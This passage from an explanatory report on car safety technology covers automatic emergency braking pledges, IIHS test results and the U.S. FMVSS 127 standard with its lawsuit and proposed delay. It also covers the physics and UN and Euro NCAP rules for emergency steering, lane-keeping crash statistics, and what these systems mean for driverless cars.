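| Federal standard, 2024 | 62 mph (100 km/h) | Avoid all contact in every run |

### The 2016 pledge

Twenty carmakers, which sold more than 99 percent of new light vehicles in the United States, promised IIHS and NHTSA in 2016 to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. They had until 2023 for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight up to 8,500 pounds (3,856 kg) and until 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). Stellantis was the last to reach the second goal, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

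Under the pledge, a system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 to 15 mph before it hit a stopped car, which leaves the moving car with 36 percent of its kinetic energy. The pledge also had no separate target for the heavier vehicles, so General Motors met it while still selling two large vans, the Chevrolet Express 2500 and GMC Savana 2500, without AEB.

The pledge spread the equipment quickly. About 90 percent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which set the federal standard. But most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover. In 2019, only 8 percent of the fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck hit the vehicle ahead were on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, while 38 percent were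 on roads with limits of 65 mph (105 km/h) or more.

NHTSA also drew on its experience with stability control. When it used its consumer ratings to encourage carmakers to fit ESC but did not require it, only about 70 percent of vehicles had it.

### Faster tests and harder targets

IIHS stopped running its original test, at 12 and 25 mph, at the end of 2022 because every vehicle was earning the top rating. The replacement runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h). As IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) explains, each vehicle approaches a dummy car and a dummy motorcycle, both in the centre of the lane and off to one side. Speed reductions earn two-thirds of the points, and warnings at least 2.1 seconds before impact, or about 40 metres away at 43 mph, earn the rest.

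The vehicles also approach a real semitrailer, but IIHS tests only the warning in that trial, and the test driver steers out of the lane. A good rating therefore doesn't show that the car would brake for a semitrailer, even though more than 400 people a year die in rear-end crashes with semitrailers in the United States.

Of the first 10 vehicles, all small SUVs, three earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable". Of the 30 that IIHS reported on in February 2025, 22 did. The second group included many larger and more expensive models, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Other IIHS figures, which NHTSA cites, also show rapid progress. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 percent for model year 2023 to 56 percent for 2024. A high price does not guarantee a good rating, since the seven vehicles that IIHS rated "poor"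 included two large Audi SUVs as well as the cheap Chevrolet Trax.

The systems performed worst with motorcycles. No car rated acceptable avoided the dummy motorcycle at 43 mph, and some were still travelling at more than 25 mph when they hit it. Cars rated poor hit it even at 31 mph when it was in the centre of the lane. This fits the crash records, in which AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes into motorcycles than into cars.

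Work vehicles do worse than passenger cars. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings of seven cargo vans and four heavy pickups. Only two of the 11, the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter and the Chevrolet BrightDrop, were rated good or acceptable in tests with vehicle targets. Five earned those ratings in the pedestrian tests. Several had more difficulty with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. IIHS suspects that the tall front ends are the cause. The sensors are near the rear-view mirror, and in some runs the system detected the child at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle got closer.

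All these vehicle tests use a target in the car's own lane. The motoring association AAA ran harder tests on four 2026 models with AEB designed for intersections, as described in Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). All four avoided a collision in the standard left-turn tests. When an oncoming vehicle turned into their path instead, three hit it.

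A vehicle about to turn looks much like any other oncoming vehicle until it starts to cross. If it is 2 metres to the side and crosses at 4 metres per second, it enters the path of the car with automatic braking half a second later. If that car is travelling at 50 km/h, its system must command full braking about a second before the car would reach the crossing point in order to stop short of it. To brake in time, the system would often have to act before the other driver had turned.

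### What the federal standard requires

Congress ordered NHTSA to write an AEB standard in a 2021 infrastructure law, and the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It covers new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds and has four main requirements:

- The system must warn and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph), and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph).
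- In NHTSA's track tests, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness.
- The system must not brake hard in two staged situations without danger.
- The system must detect its own faults, including a blocked sensor, and tell the driver.

On a motorway at 130 km/h, the system must brake, but NHTSA doesn't test whether the car stops in time.

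The maximum test speed is 100 km/h when a machine also presses the brake pedal, to imitate a driver who brakes too gently, and 80 km/h (50 mph) when nobody brakes. With the brake delay used in earlier examples, a car at 80 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop on a dry road, so the system must command full braking about 1.5 seconds before the expected impact.

In another test, both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the front car brakes. At that distance, the second car is half a second behind. If the front car slows at 0.5g, the system must command full braking within about 1.3 seconds to avoid a crash.

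European rules are less demanding. Under United Nations (UN) Regulation 152, which the European Union applies, a car has to avoid hitting a stationary car only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Between that speed and 60 km/h, it may hit the other car, but at a reduced speed.

NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It puts the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for better software, because it assumes that only 5 percent of vehicles will need an additional radar. The estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs.

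### Can carmakers meet it?

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA rejected most of their requests in November 2024 in a second notice with the same title (2024).

Both sides relied on NHTSA's 2023 tests of a vehicle that avoided contact at least once in every scenario. In three of its five runs behind a braking car, it hit the other car at about 5 km/h or less. The Alliance argued that one vehicle passing some of the time does not make a standard practicable. NHTSA replied that the vehicle cost less than the market average and had not been designed to pass. It added that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology.

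A car must pass every run, so one that usually avoids contact can still be likely to fail. If a car avoids contact 95 percent of the time in each of 20 different tests, its chance of passing all 20 at the first attempt is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The carmakers suggested requiring, for example, five successes in seven runs of each test, which would raise the chance to 93 percent. NHTSA refused, although its standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated runs in some tests.

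Carmakers must therefore design for the worst run instead of the average one. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA tests at 16 to 40 km/h in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, braking 0.15 seconds too late turns a stop just short of the target into an impact at about 20 km/h. To pass every time, the system has to brake at least that much earlier on average, based on less certain evidence.

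Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false braking. But this would barely delay braking. A car travelling at 80 km/h could start braking only 0.4 metres, or 0.02 seconds, later if it were allowed to hit the target at 10 km/h. The allowance would mainly keep cars from failing because of tiny overshoots like those in NHTSA's tests.

Even a slow car can injure a pedestrian. NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact in the pedestrian tests would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death a year. That is 4.9 percent of the benefit it expects from pedestrian AEB.

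### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the standard "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). Consumer Reports called the suit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. The new Trump administration asked for the case to be put on hold while it reviewed the standard, and the carmakers did not object (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case was still on hold in April 2026, and the court has not ruled on it.

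On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small carmakers from 2030 to 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal would keep the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA asked for evidence on whether it is practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking.

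Two years earlier, NHTSA had used its test results to argue that the industry could meet the 2029 deadline. IIHS's results don't contradict NHTSA's new, more pessimistic view, because IIHS's vehicle tests stop at 43 mph. But NHTSA gave no pass rates when it announced the delay, and the administration had changed by then, so it is hard to tell how much the test results influenced the decision.

Safety groups immediately objected to the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, whose members include insurers, called it unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. IIHS (2024) had already complained that the original five years were more than carmakers needed.

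If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives a year is right, selling new vehicles that don't meet the standard for two more years could lead to up to about 720 additional deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The real number would be lower, because many models will probably meet the standard early.

NHTSA has also delayed changes to its ratings for car buyers. It had planned to introduce stricter AEB tests for model year 2026 but postponed them by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

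Heavy trucks have no AEB requirement yet. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) proposed one for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. In July 2026 the government was planning a revised proposal, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

### Would the standard cause more false braking?

John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, told Michigan Public (2024) that the standard would "trade a reduction in front-end collisions for an increase in rear-end collisions". His argument is that cars will brake wrongly more often and that the cars behind will then hit them.

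For the first step, Toyota argued that a system that must act earlier at high speed will sometimes brake for a situation that the driver ahead was about to resolve. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change direction on their own. Both arguments are sound in principle, but neither company gave figures for how often such unnecessary braking would happen. Better sensors and software could also cancel the effect, because a system that detects danger sooner can brake earlier without braking wrongly more often.

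For the second step, the Alliance simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could. But the following driver doesn't have to react that fast. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the second one stops in time as long as its driver's reaction time is shorter than the gap between the cars in seconds. A driver who takes one second to react stops in time with a gap of 1.5 seconds but crashes with a gap of half a second. The braking in this example is also not false, since there is a pedestrian in the road.

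NHTSA called the carmakers' claims largely speculative, but it had too little data to measure how often false braking occurs. Its own cost-benefit analysis therefore assumed that the rate would stay the same under the new standard. The agency said that false braking would not occur in well-designed systems, but acknowledged that it does occur in current ones.

The estimated net benefit is at least $5.8 billion a year, and NHTSA values a life at $11.6 million, so additional false braking would have to do as much harm as 500 deaths a year to cancel the benefit. However, this margin depends on the estimates of 362 lives saved and 24,321 injuries prevented, which are based on the performance of the best vehicles in NHTSA's tests.

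### Why the tests can't measure it

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, which is braking when there is no collision to avoid. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches in one test, and between two parked vehicles in the other. JD Supra's summary of the 2023 proposal lists both tests. NHTSA runs them with and without the brake pedal pressed, and any deceleration the system adds must be below 0.25g.

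Both are well-known problems for radar. NHTSA chose them as the most common situations of this kind and acknowledges that the list is far from complete. Neither test includes an overhead bridge or the pedestrian behind a barrier that the UN rules use.

A few runs on a track also can't show that a fault is rare. A car that brakes for one steel plate in a thousand will almost certainly pass, yet it could surprise many drivers once a million such cars are on the road. If false activations happen at random, testers would have to drive 300,000 km without one to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one per 100,000 km, because a car with that rate has a 5 percent chance of going that far without any.

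Using cars already in ordinary use is the only affordable way to cover such distances. According to JD Supra, the 2023 proposal also dealt with recording data on significant AEB activations. These records could have helped show how often the systems brake and how often they do so wrongly, but the final standard does not require them.

### Recalls instead of a rate

NHTSA deals with false braking mainly through its power to investigate defects and order recalls. Carmakers have recalled vehicles because unexpected braking increased the risk of being hit from behind, and NHTSA has opened several investigations, partly in response to public petitions. It prefers this approach because investigators can assess the many forms of false braking case by case, which a fixed test cannot do.

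The Alliance considers it unfair that NHTSA can order a recall for a problem its own standard encouraged, as when a carmaker makes its system more sensitive to pass the no-contact tests and the system then brakes for shadows. It compared this to early airbags, which had to inflate so forcefully to meet the rules that they injured some people. NHTSA responded by changing the standard rather than recalling the cars.

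NHTSA rejected the comparison because early airbags needed that force to pass the test, whereas a car can pass the AEB tests without braking falsely. That is true, but a carmaker can reduce either missed or false braking by allowing more of the other, and it faces a penalty for both. NHTSA also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. The system may switch itself off in some circumstances, such as when the driver selects a towing mode, but a driver cannot disable it just because it brakes falsely.

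Complaints and recalls can reveal a bad system, but they are a poor guide to how often AEB brakes wrongly. Many drivers won't report a brief, harmless jolt, and others may report correct braking as false because they never saw the danger. Turning complaints into a rate also requires knowing how far the cars have driven.

The government estimates that AEB on heavy vehicles would prevent 19,118 crashes and 155 deaths a year, but says it cannot quantify the effect of false activations, according to Land Line's *Opponents to AEB mandate point to false activation reports*. Opponents of the mandate want the technology perfected before it is required.

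### Do cars with AEB get hit from behind more often?

If false braking were a serious hazard, more cars with AEB would be struck from behind. Cicchino found exactly this in 2017, with a 20 percent increase for cars that had both forward collision warning and AEB. PARTS's later mileage study found a 6 percent decrease. Applied to cars that would otherwise have had 100 crashes of each kind, the two results give these totals, with AEB preventing half of the striking crashes in both cases:

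| | Striking | Struck from behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AEB | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| With AEB, Cicchino's 2017 estimate | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| With AEB, PARTS's mileage study | 50 | 94 | 144 |

Even on the less favourable estimate, AEB prevents two and a half crashes for each one it adds. The added crashes may not come from false braking, since correct but late braking can also cause them. The 2017 study measured exposure in insured years, so part of the increase could also be due to owners driving more.

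The harm should shrink as more cars get AEB, because a following car with AEB is about half as likely to hit the car in front, whether or not that car had a good reason to brake. NHTSA makes this argument too. The Alliance is concerned about the transition, when cars built to the new standard will share the road with older ones that react more slowly.

As a rough estimate, false braking would cancel the benefit of AEB if each car braked falsely about once every four years and one in 100 of those activations led to a crash. In Cicchino's General Motors study, cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 5.93 times per 1,000 insured vehicle years, and AEB with a warning reduced that by 43 percent, which prevents about one crash every 400 vehicle years. A driver with a badly tuned system might well have a false activation every four years, but PARTS found that fewer cars with AEB were struck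 from behind, when it should have found more if most cars braked falsely that often.

These crash data come from systems designed before FMVSS 127, but the carmakers' objection is about the more sensitive systems they may build to meet it. Some cars on sale already come close to meeting its requirements, so researchers could compare how often, per kilometre, those cars and cars whose AEB does poorly in track tests are struck from behind. If the carmakers are right, the cars with the best test results should be struck more often.

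## Can a car steer itself out of a crash?

Above about 50 km/h, a car can usually steer round a stationary obstacle in less distance than it needs to stop. At 100 km/h, steering round it takes about half the distance that stopping does. But a swerve can cause a worse crash than the one it avoids, and United Nations (UN) rules restrict what a car may do without the driver. In marked lanes, an automatic swerve must normally stay inside the lane.

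### When steering beats braking

To stop from speed *v* with deceleration *a*, a car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). To steer round an obstacle, it has to move sideways by some distance *y* before it gets there. With a constant sideways acceleration *a*y, this takes a time of √(2*y*/*a*y), and the distance travelled along the road in that time is

*v* × √(2*y*/*a*y)

The stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. On a dry road, reasonable values are 9 m/s² for braking and 7 m/s² for turning. If the car has to move 1.8 metres, about its own width, the swerve takes 0.72 seconds at any speed:

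| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 1.8 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m |
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 10 m |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 16 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 20 m |
| 130 km/h | 72 m | 26 m |

The distances needed to stop and to swerve are equal when *v* = 2*a*√(2*y*/*a*y), which is about 46 km/h here. At 100 km/h, a car can no longer stop in time once the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, but it can still avoid the crash by swerving for another 0.8 seconds.

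If the vehicle ahead is moving, the closing speed replaces *v* in both formulas. A car doing 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 needs a gap of only 2 metres to brake to the lorry's speed, but 4 metres to steer round it. Steering is therefore most useful when the obstacle is stationary or very slow. It is also more useful when the car would only clip the obstacle. If moving half a metre sideways is enough, steering needs less distance than braking from about 24 km/h upwards.

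### What the formula leaves out

A car can't reach a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² immediately, because its front wheels must first turn and its body must start rotating. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a motorway swerve in which sideways acceleration peaked after about half a second. If it builds up steadily over that time, moving 1.8 metres sideways takes 0.95 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 26 metres. Brakes also take time to respond, which lengthens the stopping distance at that speed from 43 to 49 metres. With both delays included, swerving and stopping take the same distance at about 47 km/h, almost the same speed as without them.

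In the steering test of the American stability control standard, a car travelling at 80 km/h has to move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds. It travels about 24 metres in that time, while stopping from the same speed takes about 32 metres, including the brake delay. So even a car that barely passes can move aside in about three-quarters of its stopping distance, provided that a driver or an automatic system turns the wheel as fast as the test machine does.

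A car needs more room than the formula gives, because it also has to straighten up. After 0.72 seconds of turning at 7 m/s², it is moving sideways at 5 metres per second. Steering back equally hard takes another 0.72 seconds and carries it another 1.8 metres to the side, so the whole manoeuvre uses about the width of a lane. To end up only 1.8 metres to the side, the car has to start straightening halfway. It then needs 28 metres of road at 100 km/h, and steering needs less distance than braking only at speeds above about 66 km/h.

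On a wet road with half the grip, the stopping distance doubles, but the swerving distance grows by only 41 percent. At 100 km/h, the car would need 86 metres to stop and 28 metres to swerve. But if the system overestimates the grip, it may attempt a turn that the tyres can't deliver, and the car may hit the obstacle or spin. A car that brakes too hard for the surface still slows down in its lane.

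The tyres also have to share their grip between turning and braking. If they can provide 9 m/s² in total and the turn uses 7, at most √(9² − 7²), or 5.7 m/s², remains for braking. During the 0.72 seconds of the swerve, the car could slow from 100 to about 85 km/h. But if automatic braking is already using all the grip, it has to brake less hard before the car can turn.

### Who begins the turn

Emergency steering support strengthens or corrects an evasive turn that the driver has begun, while automatic emergency steering begins the turn itself. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, makes the same distinction. It defines emergency steering support as a system that "supports the driver steering input" when a collision is likely.

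With steering support, the driver chooses when to swerve and to which side. This simplifies the system's task, because turning the wheel is evidence that the driver has noticed the obstacle and picked a way round it. Steering support can't help a driver who is looking at a phone, which is the case automatic braking handles best. Automatic steering could help that driver, but only if the system can find a safe path without human judgement.

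### How stability control helps

A car with electronic stability control (ESC) can use its brakes to tighten an evasive turn. In a swerve to the left, braking the left rear wheel pulls the nose further left. For this, the car doesn't need a motor strong enough to turn the steering wheel against the driver's hands.

Ordinary ESC would not steer a car around an obstacle by itself, because it makes the car follow the steering wheel. If the driver turns too little to clear the obstacle, the car follows that path into it and ESC detects no error. Steering support therefore has to raise the target yaw rate above what the driver's steering angle calls for. If it sharpened the turn without raising the target, ESC could treat the extra rotation as the start of a spin and brake against it.

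Once the car is past the obstacle, the driver has to steer back, and the car's rotation must reverse quickly. The rear tyres may then slide. If they do, ESC brakes the outer front wheel to stop the spin.

ESC can also steer. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* (2021), a draft that reprints the UN steering rules, includes a "corrective steering function", which covers brief automatic changes of steering angle that counter a side wind, keep the car in its lane or stabilise it when the grip differs between the two sides. If the right wheels are on ice and the left on dry asphalt, hard braking pulls the car to the left, and a small turn of the front wheels to the right can cancel the pull.

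### Planning braking and steering together

Separate braking and steering systems could easily demand more combined grip than the tyres have. Yu and colleagues built a single controller for both. It uses model predictive control, in which a computer simulates the next few seconds with a mathematical model of the car and searches for the best sequence of steering and speed changes. The computer carries out the first step, then plans again. The controller can choose any path within a drivable area.

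In the researchers' emergency test, a car was travelling at 126 km/h on a curved motorway when a stationary car appeared 35 metres ahead. Braking alone at 9 m/s² would have taken 68 metres to stop the car, so it would have hit the stationary one at about 88 km/h. The controller instead steered into the next lane and slowed the car to 72 km/h, the speed the researchers had chosen for handing control back to a human driver.

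About two seconds in, as the car settled into the new lane, the controller reduced the braking and used the grip to countersteer. Yu and colleagues also tested models that ignore the fact that braking and steering share the available grip. In a separate test on a bend, these models produced cornering speeds above the maximum calculated by the full model. The simplification saved only a few milliseconds of computing time.

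The car avoided the crash only in a simulation, with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. If its sensors had first needed 0.2 seconds to recognise the stopped car, as in Bosch's simulation of automatic braking, it would have travelled 7 of the 35 metres in that time, leaving 28. By the estimate with gradual build-up, moving 1.8 metres sideways takes 33 metres at this speed, so the car would probably still have hit the obstacle, though perhaps not squarely.

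The researchers also ran the controller in a real car, a modified Lexus LC 500, on an oval and part of a racetrack. The car reached 128 km/h and used nearly all the available grip in the bends, but no obstacles appeared in its path. The runs still show that the computing is feasible. A laptop took 60 to 70 milliseconds on average to compute each plan. In 64 of 1,158 cases it reached its limit of 100 milliseconds, and the car could then continue with its last successful plan.

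In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested a real car against sudden obstacles, but the car was a small electric vehicle weighing 925 kg and travelled at only about 18 to 25 km/h. They measured the difficulty of each test by dividing the sideways distance the car had to move by the farthest it could move sideways in the time left. A value of 1 means the car can avoid the obstacle only by steering as hard as possible.

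The on-board computer could update its plan only five times a second. With so little time to search, model predictive control often produced steering commands that were far too strong. In the hardest test, with 1.4 seconds left and a difficulty of 0.95, it found no way round the obstacle.

The researchers therefore added a much simpler planner, which imitates a person who steers to the side as fast as possible without braking. Its plan is worked out in advance, so it can help when the main planner's optimal plan would arrive too late. A weighting rule gives the simpler planner more influence when the main one fails or approaches the steering limit. The combined system avoided the obstacle in the hardest test, and its steering was smoother in easier ones.

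None of these cars needed to swerve. Even in the hardest test, the car was about 10 metres from the obstacle and could have stopped in about 3. The low speeds made the tests safe, but at 100 km/h the car would travel 5.6 metres between plans. The planner also sometimes sped the car up because steering alone could not move it far enough sideways. On a public road, speeding up would make the crash worse if the manoeuvre failed.

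### Why a wrong swerve is worse than wrong braking

A car that swerves leaves the path it would have stayed on under braking, so the system must check that the space the car is entering is empty and will stay empty for the next few seconds. This requires sensors that cover more than the road straight ahead.

On an ordinary two-lane road, the free space to steer into may be the oncoming lane. If a car at 80 km/h spends two seconds there while another approaches at the same speed, the two cars together cover 89 metres. The system would have to detect the oncoming car from at least that far away, possibly past a stopped lorry that blocks the view. If it fails to detect the car, swerving turns a rear-end crash that braking would have softened into a head-on crash.

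On a motorway, the danger comes from behind. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which governs steering equipment, has a formula for lane changes that the driver orders and the car carries out. A vehicle approaching in the next lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second behind. The distance this requires is

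(*v*rear − *v*) × 0.4 + (*v*rear − *v*)²/(2 × 3) + *v* × 1

with speeds in metres per second. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the one behind is doing 130, they must be at least 43 metres apart. If the car has already braked to 60 km/h, the distance grows to 87 metres. Cars approved for these lane changes must be able to detect a motorcycle 55 metres behind them, which would not be far enough in the second case. In an emergency, a designer might reasonably expect the driver behind to brake harder, but that passes some of the danger on to someone else.

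False activations would also be more dangerous. If the car brakes because its radar misidentifies a bridge as a stopped lorry, the driver behind has a chance to react, but if it swerves, it may hit a vehicle alongside before that driver can respond.

Pedestrians pose another problem because they move. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a second and could step into the gap the car is steering towards. Braking gives everyone more time, whichever way the pedestrian goes.

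### Who is responsible for the swerve

Automatic steering, unlike steering support, sets the car's direction for the driver, so United Nations rules require that the driver can always override it. Under those rules, as reprinted by the Australian Government, the driver of a car with assisted steering remains "at all times in primary control". For emergency steering, the rules limit the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

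That safeguard has limited value in a swerve that lasts less than a second. A driver needs about 0.7 seconds to recognise an emergency and respond, by which time the car may already be beside the obstacle. The driver is still legally in control, but in practice the system has determined the car's path, so a carmaker would find it hard to blame the driver for a resulting collision.

The rules are stricter about signals from outside the car. They do not allow general approval of steering controlled by roadside beacons or other external transmitters, partly because of concerns about who would have primary control.

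### What the UN rules allow

Regulation 79's term for automatic emergency steering is "emergency steering function". Provisions that came into force on 16 October 2018 allow it for two kinds of danger. The first is a vehicle in an adjacent lane, when either vehicle drifts towards the other or the driver starts to move into that lane. The second is an obstacle in the car's own path.

The system may act only when it detects a risk of collision, and it must monitor the surroundings while it is active. It must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It must warn the driver by light and by either sound or touch by the time it starts to steer.

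The main restriction is that an automatic swerve must not cross lane markings. If one side has no marking, the car may end up no more than 0.75 metres further over in that direction. The only exception is for a car that is already changing lanes or drifting out of its lane, which the system may steer back. This is the safest kind of automatic steering because the car has only just left the space it is returning to.

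In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. That is enough to avoid a cyclist near the edge of the lane or a parked car that sticks out into it, but passing a stopped car directly ahead would mean moving sideways at least 1.8 metres. The rules therefore exclude the manoeuvre in which steering has its clearest advantage over braking.

A system for ordinary automatic lane changes could not steer a car out of a crash either. Its sideways acceleration may not exceed 1 m/s² beyond what any bend in the road requires. At that rate, moving 1.8 metres sideways takes 1.9 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 53 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop.

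The 2018 text of the regulation has no standard test to show that a swerve won't hit another road user. Until countries agree on one, the manufacturer has to give the testing body documents and evidence, which the two then discuss and agree on. The regulation has since had another series of amendments, and GRVA, the UN working party responsible for it, was still discussing changes in 2026.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

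Euro NCAP tests automatic braking for cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists in many positions across the car's width. For some of these positions, a carmaker can use steering to meet the requirements. Steering support can count in the following cases:

| Obstacle | Lowest speed | Within the lane | Partly into the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 60 km/h | Car would clip it | Car would hit it more squarely |
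| Stationary motorcycle | 60 km/h | Near the edge of the car's front | Closer to the middle |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ahead, moving the same way | 50 km/h | Towards the edge | Closer to the middle |

These minimum speeds make sense because braking usually needs less distance than steering at lower speeds. Steering support may take the car partly into the next lane only if the system can check that there is free space there. If something is in the way, Euro NCAP judges the car on its warning and braking instead.

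Automatic steering can earn credit only if it avoids the collision completely and keeps the car in its lane. The system has to find enough free space in the lane, and brake or warn the driver if there isn't any. A car can get credit for moving partly out of its lane only if the driver, rather than the system, starts the steering.

Steering tests are less uniform than braking tests. Each carmaker explains its system to Euro NCAP and proposes a specific test, which the laboratory then carries out. This makes sense for a new technology whose designs may differ a lot, but it makes different carmakers' systems hard to compare.

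Euro NCAP also allows a car to hold back its warning and braking if a driver monitor detects that the driver is paying attention. This applies when the car is approaching another car or a motorcycle from behind and would hit it in one of the less central positions. If the driver is distracted, the system must still perform as the carmaker predicted. This could prevent unnecessary braking when a driver is about to steer round something, provided the monitor is accurate.

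### What lane keeping has done to crashes

In November 2025, PARTS estimated how five features affect crashes, but emergency steering was not among them. The closest of the five was lane keeping, which steers a car back when it begins to drift out of its lane. Euro NCAP tests a more urgent version called emergency lane keeping, which its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) defines as an automatic correction of the car's heading that is on by default.

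PARTS compared cars with lane systems to cars without any, using crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. These are the reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Equipment | All road departures | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |

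Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. Cars with a warning, lane keeping and lane centring also had 12 percent fewer fatal or serious road departures, with an interval from 0.9 to 21.2 percent. PARTS says this combination had the greatest effect, but the table doesn't show that centring adds anything to lane keeping. The intervals for a warning alone and for a warning with lane keeping also overlap, so the benefit of the steering itself is uncertain.

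These effects are far smaller than that of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which reduced rear-end striking crashes by 49 percent. One likely reason is that many drivers turn lane keeping off. PARTS cites research showing that drivers use it less than the other features in the study. If half the drivers had switched it off and were otherwise similar to the rest, a measured reduction of 5.3 percent would mean a reduction of 10.6 percent for those who used it.

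Such small estimates are also very sensitive to the choice of control crashes. PARTS again used crashes in which the car was struck from behind, but road departures are relatively more common in rural areas with higher speed limits. If cars with lane keeping were struck from behind 6 percent less often per mile for reasons unrelated to the system, the true reduction in road departures would be 11 percent instead of 5.3 percent. If they were struck 6 percent more often, the true effect would be about zero.

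PARTS left out head-on crashes and sideswipes because police reports didn't show which vehicle had left its lane first. Lane keeping might prevent some of these crashes, so its effect on road departures may be only part of its benefit.

Even a small percentage can matter, because leaving the road is so dangerous. In the data, cars without any lane system had 6,750 fatal or serious road departures, and 12 percent of those is about 800. Cars without AEB had 4,680 fatal or serious crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead, and AEB might have prevented about 2,000 of these or made them less severe. By this rough comparison, the full set of lane features would do about two-fifths as much as AEB to reduce fatal and serious crashes, but the interval around the 12 percent is wide, so the share could be anywhere from very little to nearly three-quarters.

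Drivers are more likely to leave a system on if it doesn't annoy them. From 2026, Euro NCAP also scores lane support on how smoothly and intuitively it works in everyday driving, in response to complaints about intrusive or unpredictable interventions.

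## How far do these systems lead to driverless collision avoidance?

Driverless cars use much of the technology that engineers developed for electronic stability control (ESC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). But a large part of their safety seems to come from staying out of situations that call for emergency braking, which neither ESC nor AEB does. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. On city streets, its cars have had about two-thirds fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

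### What carries over

Computer-controlled brakes carry over most directly to driverless cars. AEB already uses the ones developed for ESC, and a driverless car's computer also brakes by electronic command, but it does so every time the car brakes. A driverless car still benefits from stability control because its computer can give commands that need more grip than the road provides. Pitschi and colleagues' driverless race car, for example, started to spin after too much throttle.

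AEB already combines radar with cameras, tracks the objects they detect and calculates whether the car can still stop. Waymo's cars do the same with more information, including detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark.

Regulators have also come to accept that a car may brake when its driver has not. Japanese regulations did not allow Honda's 2003 car to stop itself, while the 2024 American standard will require new cars to do so. However, the rules for AEB and emergency steering assume that a human is in charge, so they do not settle who is responsible for the system's mistakes when there is no driver.

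### What does not carry over

AEB can refrain from braking when the sensor evidence is weak, because a driver is supposed to be watching the road. It is very useful even though it fails to prevent about half of rear-end crashes. A driverless car that missed half of the stopped cars in its path would crash too often to be usable.

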